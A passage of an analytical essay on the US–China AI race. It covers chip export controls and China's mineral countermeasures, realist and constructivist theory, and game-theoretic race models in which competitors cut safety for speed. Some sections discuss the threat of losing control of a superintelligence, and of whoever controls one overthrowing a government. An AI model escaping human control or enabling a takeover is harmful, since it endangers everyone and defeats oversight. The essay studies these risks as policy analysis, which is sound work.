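|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm heavily and may strike first. *Cyber capability for now; general-purpose models if they can defeat a nuclear deterrent* | A security dilemma, but both sides can be safe at once. *Data centres; general-purpose models if nuclear deterrents survive them* |
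| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and its targets get some warning. *No clear AI example* | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. *Shared safety research* |

Offensive and defensive uses of general-purpose models are hard to tell apart. A model that writes software for a hospital can also help write malware, and its owner can switch it from one to the other in minutes by giving it new instructions. Other states can see an army move its tanks to the border, but they can't see this switch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead.

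Whether advanced AI favours attack or defence depends mostly on how it affects nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so leave a rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Others expect spies to steal the technology before any advantage matters much. Nobody can test these claims yet, and that is a problem because beliefs about the offence-defence balance can do as much damage as the balance itself. In 1914 Europe's generals believed that attack had the advantage and planned quick offensives, which machine guns and trenches then stopped.

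Cyber capability is a stronger candidate for the doubly dangerous world. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same work whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it. Defenders also have a reason to break into foreign networks, since that is one of the best ways to learn what attacks are coming. Ben Buchanan pointed out in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that a government that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to watch or to prepare an attack. Offence probably has the advantage for now, because an attacker needs only one way in, and many hospitals, utilities and government offices are slow to install security updates.

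### How the balance changes with investment

The attacker's advantage in cyber operations may not last. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, if a long border has very few soldiers on either side, adding some to both sides helps the attacker, who can slip through a gap. Once the defender has enough soldiers to guard the whole border, no gaps remain.

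Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender who spend equal amounts each find any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses, and the probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for each flaw. The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. That is about 39 per cent when each side finds 5 per cent of the flaws and 94 per cent when each finds half, but only 9 per cent when each finds 99 per cent.

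Garfinkel and Dafoe think this helps to predict the effects of AI where AI mainly does more of what people already do, such as searching for flaws. On that view, better AI could eventually make computer networks safer than ever. But countries would first have to pass through the middle of the curve, where attackers do best. The result also depends on the defender repairing every flaw it finds and on both sides improving together. It is little help in predicting the effects of wholly new weapons, such as an engineered pathogen, where an attacker might need only one success while the defender would have to protect a whole population.

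Data centres are easier to place. They belong in the top row because satellites cannot show what the chips inside are doing. They belong in the right-hand column because, as long as both countries keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack, extra computing power does not let either conquer the other. Both can have a great many data centres and remain safe. That placement would change if the computing power produced something that threatened a nuclear deterrent, and the temptation to attack the data centres would also grow.

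The doubly stable world has at least one plausible AI example. Rendall and his co-authors suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under human control, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this to the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The comparison is good but imperfect, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, while a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better weapon.

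Offensive realists doubt that the offence–defence balance can explain this much. They call the concept vague and note that armies use most weapons for both attack and defence. Charles Glaser answers that analysts should compare how a conflict would go if both sides had a technology with how it would go if neither did, rather than sort weapons one by one. This is a sensible test, but analysts know too little about advanced AI to learn much from applying it.

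### Chips and minerals

The longest series of moves and countermoves in the AI rivalry concerns the chips used to train and run AI systems. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that America needed as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The US government tightened the controls a year later, and its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, described advanced chips as critical for military advantage.

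On 2 December 2024, the agency published another round of rules and added 140 companies and other organisations to its trade blacklist. The stated aim, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024), was to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips with significant military uses. The next day China, citing its own national security, banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

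The two governments then escalated the dispute. China put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In late September the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and ten days later China broadened its rare earth controls. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended the mineral ban and many of the other controls for a year, and the United States suspended its new ownership rule.

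The truce did not cover remote access to chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). To stop this, the American government introduced a rule in November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest AI companies train on clusters more than a hundred times that size.

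The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and other penalties. The official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the rule as protection against foreign actors who would use American technology to threaten the United States. The agency's press release describes it more modestly, as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was blunter in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), calling China America's "foremost enemy" and saying the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

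Chinese officials described the same rule as an attack. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said Washington had stretched the idea of national security and interfered in trade between China and other countries, and promised countermeasures if it persisted. A Foreign Ministry spokesman accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries without reason. This is fairly close to the pattern Jervis described, in that each government says its own controls protect national security and the other's use it as an excuse.

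The rule also shows how hard it is to separate threatening uses of computing power from harmless ones. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because they are deemed less of a threat. The exemption is an attempt to move some data centres into the bottom row of Jervis's table. It works only if someone can check what the chips are doing, and the rule leaves much of that checking to data centres and chip exporters, who must investigate their own customers.

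Changes in what the controls cover also make reassurance harder. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency once advised that merely providing computing power was not subject to its export regulations. According to the National Law Review, the agency now maintains that renting the chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Chinese officials who are told that the controls are narrow therefore have reason to wonder whether they will stay narrow.

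China's response was milder than its language. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and the rule took effect, China extended its suspension of the mineral ban by two months. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese trade researcher called this goodwill, though the ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, noted that China had kept its whole system of export controls and prolonged the pause only until about the end of the trade truce. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20 per cent on China.

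This exchange only partly fits the security dilemma. In a pure security dilemma, harm to the rival is a by-product of self-protection. The chip controls are meant to hold China back, so Chinese officials who say this are reading them correctly, even if the American motive is defensive. The spiral has also given way to something closer to mutual deterrence. The threat of losing minerals helped make Washington back down in 2025, and both governments have since stopped short of using their strongest measures. This restraint may not last, because each is trying to reduce its dependence on the other, and success would leave it with less to lose from the next round.

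### What drives the rivalry

Offensive realists think the structure of the international system is enough to explain such behaviour. John Mearsheimer set out their case in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Great powers want to survive, no authority protects them, all of them can hurt each other, and none can be certain what the others intend. A state is therefore safest when it is much stronger than all the others, and it should take a chance to become so if the likely losses are acceptable. Because armies have great trouble crossing oceans, Mearsheimer thought no state could dominate the whole world unless it gained clear nuclear superiority over its rivals.

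Maurizio Tinnirello applied this theory to AI in a 2019 chapter, *Offensive Realism and the Insecure Structure of the International System*. If AI could make global dominance possible, the international system would push states to seek dominance and to fear that others would achieve it first. The winner could replace anarchy with a hierarchy under its control. On this account, replacing hawkish leaders with gentler ones would not help much, because the new leaders would face the same danger.

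The argument depends heavily on whether a lead in AI can become lasting dominance. If it can, a great power that holds back is taking a terrible risk. If nuclear deterrence survives, or rivals can steal or copy the important advances within months, pursuing dominance gains a state very little and still provokes a response. Offensive realism also has some trouble explaining American conduct. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government seeking the largest possible lead. Defenders of the sales say they keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. An offensive realist can accept that explanation, but then the theory is consistent with both selling the chips and withholding them, so it does not predict much.

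Defensive realists also start from anarchy, but they expect states to want security more than dominance. Waltz, for example, thought that states unite against one that grows too strong. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser argued that states in a self-help system should sometimes cooperate, because an arms race can leave a state less secure than restraint would. A state can also make its peaceful intentions easier to believe by giving up something a greedy state would never give up. This works best when defence has the advantage, since the state can then show restraint without leaving itself open to attack.

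Another realist, Sebastian Rosato, denies that a defensive advantage removes the problem. AI lends his view some support, because technology that favours the defender this year may favour the attacker after the next advance. Defensive realists can reply that such shifts make it more valuable to track the balance between attack and defence. They can also point out that arming has its own risks, which a race to build superintelligence would increase if it led developers to neglect safety.

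Alexander Wendt's *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) argues that the absence of a common authority does not by itself make states rivals or friends. When two strangers meet, neither has grounds to assume the worst, and each learns what to expect from what the other does next. If they threaten each other often enough, they become enemies who interpret everything as a threat. Wendt later observed that five North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than five hundred British ones. Britain could do far more damage, so the difference lies in what Americans believe about the two governments.

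Wendt therefore thinks governments could also learn their way out of a rivalry, as Mikhail Gorbachev tried to do by making concessions that did not fit the old picture of the Soviet Union. Charles Glaser replies that Wendt has changed the meaning of the term. Jervis used "security dilemma" for a situation that geography and technology create before any misunderstanding, while Wendt uses it for the distrust that grows out of interaction. Both the situation and the distrust seem to matter in AI competition. American and Chinese officials have decades of suspicion to draw on, but even if they saw each other as friendlier, they would find it no easier to tell what a data centre is for.

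In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely agree. They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has stressed the need to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Regulation would cost such companies money, which gives them a reason to use fear of China to argue against it.

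The companies' interest in this claim is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false, and others make the claim too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. Because officials in Beijing also read such statements, they can create the race they describe.

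Domestic politics explains some moves better than any theory of anarchy does. The Commerce Department said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement within the government. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, told Global Times that political pressure and struggles between departments had driven it. Some officials in Beijing seem to see it the same way. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thinks this is why they value their relationship with Trump himself. If she is right, Chinese officials do not treat the United States as a single hostile actor, which has made their response calmer.

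### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The public evidence suggests that China's government wants leadership in AI but has not organised a sprint to superintelligence. Its 2017 development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The *AI Plus* plan of August 2025 mostly concerns using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and sets a target of 90 per cent use of new AI devices and agents by 2030. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has shown the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have published many of their best models for anyone to download, which a government that saw AI as a weapon for securing world dominance would be unlikely to allow.

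China's attitude to American chips suggests the same, at least in the short run. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A government that expected the next year or two to decide the future of the world would probably take every chip it could get. China's government seems more concerned about depending on an adversary, and prepared to accept slower progress to avoid it. This is still a security motive, and American controls have strengthened it.

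Some evidence points the other way. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported earlier that year that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing they might reveal secrets. Spending is harder to interpret. In 2025 Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single year. But Chinese companies might well have spent more if the United States had let them buy the chips.

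Company leaders' statements are also weak evidence of what their governments want. The American government does not necessarily share the ambitions of OpenAI's founders, and China's government has much more power over its companies than they have over it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that Americans invented almost all of the race is therefore somewhat overstated if it covers ambition in general, but fairly accurate for a state-led race to superintelligence. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can rule out a secret programme, but a very large one would be hard to hide because of the chips and electricity it would need.

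Realists can fairly reply that, even if all of this is right, intentions can change and a government cannot know what another will intend later. The United States had no serious atomic bomb programme in 1939 but used two bombs in 1945. If Chinese leaders are not racing, it may be because they do not yet believe in superintelligence, and a striking advance could change their minds within a month. The chips, engineers and power stations they have assembled for hospitals and factories would then be available for building it.

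This matters a great deal in the harsher version of the trust dilemma, where restraint made sense only above about 86 per cent confidence that the other side would hold back. Suppose Washington were certain that China is holding back today but put the chance of that changing at 5 per cent a year. Its confidence would fall to about 86 per cent after three years and 60 per cent after ten. Promising a decade of restraint would therefore be unwise, even if China were entirely sincere when it made its own promise.

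Chinese officials have no more reason to trust that an American commitment will last than Americans have to trust a Chinese one. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Rendall and his co-authors warn that if each side races now because the other might later change its mind, the United States may goad China into a contest it has not yet chosen to enter.

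But each government can revise its choice over the next ten years. It can hold back for now and change course if the other does, provided that it would notice in time. If China turned towards a race, it would probably put its leading laboratories under state control, stop publishing advanced models and concentrate its chips in a few places. Each of these steps would be at least partly visible from outside. The signs may become harder to read as methods improve, since Rendall and colleagues expect developers to be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually.

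## How a race trades safety for speed

Competition in AI can be dangerous even if the competitors never attack each other. A developer can often save time by testing a system less, or by building it before anyone knows how to control it. Each competitor decides for itself how much of this risk to take, although a bad enough accident would harm them all. The security dilemma explains why states might hurry, and researchers have used formal models of technology races to study how hurrying affects safety.

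### Capability, safety and enmity

Most of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Only the winner finishes its AI, so only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

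A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and *e* is 1. If A takes complete precautions, its score is −0.1. B can beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which gives it a nearly 70 per cent chance of success, whereas A's victory would be worth nothing to it. A then has to cut its own safety to get back ahead, and B responds by cutting its safety further. This stops when A's safety reaches 0.3, because B could then draw level only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain. A therefore wins the race with a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

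The leader's safety is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, *e*, with a maximum of 1. If *e* were 0.5, A could keep its safety at 0.6, because B would mind A's success less and stop undercutting sooner. A closer race is much more dangerous, and if B's capability were 0.85 and *e* were 1, the chance of disaster would be 95 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so these percentages are not forecasts. But their assumptions do imply that hostility and a close race both push the leader towards recklessness, even if the leader would much prefer to be careful.

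### Knowing a rival's progress

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, since giving up every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
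|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even their own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less reason to do so.

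This is not always true. With two teams and both μ and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private. More teams usually increase the danger, but when capabilities are private and μ is high, adding teams can reduce it, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

The finding need not conflict with Keohane and Martin's view that information helps states cooperate. The teams in this model choose once and cannot make a deal, so they have no promises to check. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other when they need an agreement.

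### How decisive a lead is

In the original model, the state with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves more luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and speed but gives the state that is behind some chance of winning. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first state wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state ahead by 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 82 per cent when it is 5, and 95 per cent when it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

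More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because taking slightly less care raises a state's chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and his co-authors prove this for states that know only their own capability and for states that know no one's capability, including their own. For states that know each other's capability, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided by luck. In their simulations of this case, risk rises with decisiveness over most of the range in between.

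Whether openness makes a race safer also depends on decisiveness (*m*). With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. The threshold of 6 is specific to those inputs, but the mathematics shows that the order can reverse, so secrecy is not safer in general. When *m* is low, luck matters a lot and a close rival gains little by cutting corners, so the leader can be careful. A state that cannot see its rival may take risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind.

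Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, hoping to discourage the United States. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four.

The main example given of growing decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the requirements became clearer, the American government spent heavily on the project. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

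These examples fit the model but barely test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. The missile case is more about how many weapons the United States built than how carefully it built them. The Second World War would also explain most of the rush to build the atomic bomb. Still, the argument about decisiveness is a useful warning for AI. Governments that believe the next few training runs will decide the race have a reason to neglect safety, even if that belief is wrong.

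Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness matters, because both sides run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. This version seems closer to AI than the original assumption, because a company that finishes second has usually trained and used powerful systems too.

### Pausing or racing

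In both models, a state with maximum enmity considers a rival's success exactly as bad as a disaster. This leaves out governments that badly want to avoid defeat but want to avoid extinction even more. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model such governments in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and argue that a pause on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

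Each of two states either races or pauses. Pausing means complete safety (*s* = 1). Racing means *s* = 0.85, so a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues use four other quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*.
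- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be on the same scale. It is worth −*C* to both states and can be far worse than defeat.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, should represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, though, one state always wins, so σ really measures how much luck matters. It is the inverse of decisiveness in the Emery-Xu model: a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.

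Take two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest (Δ = 0, *W* = 1) with σ at 0.1. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82 per cent. The formulas give each state these expected payoffs:

| What the two states do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
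| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this region preemption, and with these payoffs it is a prisoner's dilemma. When *C* is 5, each state prefers a mutual pause but would race against a racing rival. This region, which they call trust, is the trust dilemma. When *C* is 10, each state does slightly better by pausing even if its rival races, so both pause out of fear. Roussel and colleagues call this region safe harmony.

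Two thresholds for *C* separate the regions. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If its rival pauses, a state will also pause if *C* is at least (*W* / (1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *q* − 1. If its rival races, the state will still pause if *C* is at least (*sW* / (1 − *s*)) × (exp((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1. In the example, these thresholds are about 1.59 and 8.86.

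The fourth region, subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. When *C* is 3, two equal states fall in the trust region. But if one of them has a lead of 0.2, it wins 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader is better off pausing whatever the other does, because it will probably win anyway. Its pause makes racing more attractive to the laggard, which races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and the loser gets nothing.

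Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7 removes this problem, and both states pause. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, has a similar result. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

The same change can also move two equal states out of preemption. With *W* at 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold falls from 1.59 to 0.81, so states with a *C* of 1 enter the trust region. More luck also helps, since doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16, which moves states with a *C* of 3 from trust to safe harmony.

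In the model, both states will pause if a catastrophe is bad enough, provided that racing carries some risk and pausing carries none. The model does not establish the value of *C* or whether real governments are near either threshold. Roussel and colleagues also assume the 15 per cent risk, basing it on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of control. The surveys did not measure how much danger a race adds. With a 5 per cent risk instead, the lower threshold almost doubles to 2.93, and two states with a *C* of 2 move from trust back to preemption.

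The formulas also assume that when both states pause, one of them still wins safely, as if safety research always succeeded in the end. They therefore model a delay, which is more attractive than a ban that might last forever. A government that expected a long ban to deny it large benefits would need a higher *C* before it agreed to it.

Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimate of *C* is rising. They cite warnings from scientists, polls, Biden's executive order and the international summits that followed. But the order did not last, and American polls are weak evidence of how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race.

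### Choosing more than once

States would choose repeatedly how fast to develop AI, rather than choosing once between racing and pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, while safety research raises the threshold of capability that the world can handle. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is above that threshold. In one equilibrium, evenly matched firms both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but race if they are well above it. If AI competition works like this, restraint is easier to begin early. Faster safety research may not prevent a race, because an equilibrium in which both firms race can survive even when safety improves almost as fast as capability possibly can.

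*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh. In the model, a race can continue indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. The last result reverses Armstrong's warning about information. The difference makes sense because a firm that can respond over time has a use for knowing whether its rival is still holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's case is probably more relevant to two governments trying to keep an agreement.

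### A catastrophe that harms the winner

People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that they count against racing.

A system that could defeat the armed forces of the great powers could also defeat the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's survival even if the state had beaten China to it. Katzke and Futerman also think losing control is more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap. Control methods that worked on the previous system might then fail on the new one, with little time to replace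 them. A race makes this worse by moving people and money from safety to speed.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack to stop the project, and that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overthrow their own government. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built one, and would race only if it expected others to. This situation is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections need not be perfect, because the greater the advantage of mutual restraint over a mutual race, the less confident each state needs to be that the other is holding back.

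The Roussel model supports that inference. When *C* is 2, pausing is the better choice for two equal states in the example above only if each is at least 79 per cent sure that the other will pause. When *C* is 5, about 20 per cent is enough, but governments would have to agree that *C* is 5.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much depends on such judgements. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it, because 10 per cent is less than 20. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build it. Officials who put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent would need to be more than 99 per cent sure. Officials who also took seriously the dangers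 of war and of a domestic takeover would need less certainty.

The two governments may also disagree about the value of *C*. In the Roussel model, a state with a *C* of 1 races whatever its rival does. If China thought *C* was 1 and the United States thought it was 5, China would race, and the United States would race in response. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race that the other considers a terrible mistake. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well informed, which is reasonable in a reply to people who assume the same, but their argument therefore doesn't cover this case.

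A government might also understand the risk and still care more about dominance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down for safety while its rival races therefore becomes less secure, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. This follows from the formula, but the formula leaves out the harm from a catastrophe. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control lies in the future. Many officials might think the same way, especially if they expected to leave office before anything went wrong. Rendall and colleagues think officials in a race might accept even a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

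The atomic bomb project is an imperfect precedent. According to Katzke and Futerman, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The project continued because calculations showed that the bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, so the case does not show that a government would accept a 10 per cent risk. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear. By then, fear of losing no longer explained those risks well.

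### Would winning be decisive?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first state to build artificial general intelligence would dominate the others. Both are also Rendall's co-authors, and Dung worked on the Roussel paper, so these papers represent fewer independent views than their number suggests.

A small lead in AI may not be decisive. A country with AI thirty steps beyond today's might overwhelm one with today's AI, but not one that was only a step behind. Catching up also tends to be easier than leading, because a follower can train its models on the answers of the leader's models or steal the models themselves. On a five-level scale of security, where the highest level can withstand the best-resourced states, AI companies are at about level two or three by one estimate. Military power also depends partly on having large numbers of weapons,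 which factories cannot produce as fast as software improves.

The main reply is that AI could take over AI research and improve so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but answer that such rapid improvement would also make it harder for any government to stay in control of its AI, and a state that lost control would not dominate anyone. This is a good answer to someone who expects both a sudden leap and a safe victory, but it doesn't rule out either one.

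They present their argument as a series of payoff tables, starting with a prisoner's dilemma that assigns 4 to racing alone, 3 to mutual restraint, 2 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. The risks of racing lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but the dilemma remains because each side is still tempted to race alone. Doubts about dominance then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. The benefits of cooperation raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which produces a trust dilemma. They say that only the order of the numbers matters, but that order depends on their own judgements, so the tables make the argument easier to follow without adding evidence for it.

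A less decisive victory does not necessarily make restraint easier, because losing control of a superintelligence too weak to overwhelm a great power might also be less catastrophic. In the Roussel model, two equal states with a *W* of 1 and a *C* of 2 are in the trust region. If *W* fell to 0.7 and *C* to 0.5, they would be back in preemption, competing for a smaller prize at a risk that each considered worth taking. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest if superintelligence is overwhelmingly powerful, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt.

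Supporters of racing can also argue that if a rival is going to race anyway, joining in adds little danger. The Roussel numbers support this. One racing state creates a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe and two create 15 per cent, while joining raises the second state's chance of winning from 18 to 50 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing could provoke one that would otherwise have held back. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. In 2025 they saw no race to artificial general intelligence under way, partly because governments were spending relatively little on advanced AI and researchers still moved between countries.

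Their last reason for doubting that anyone could get far enough ahead to dominate is that a rival facing defeat might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. That could well prevent a decisive victory, but it would also bring the two countries close to war.

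## Shifts in power and the incentive to strike first

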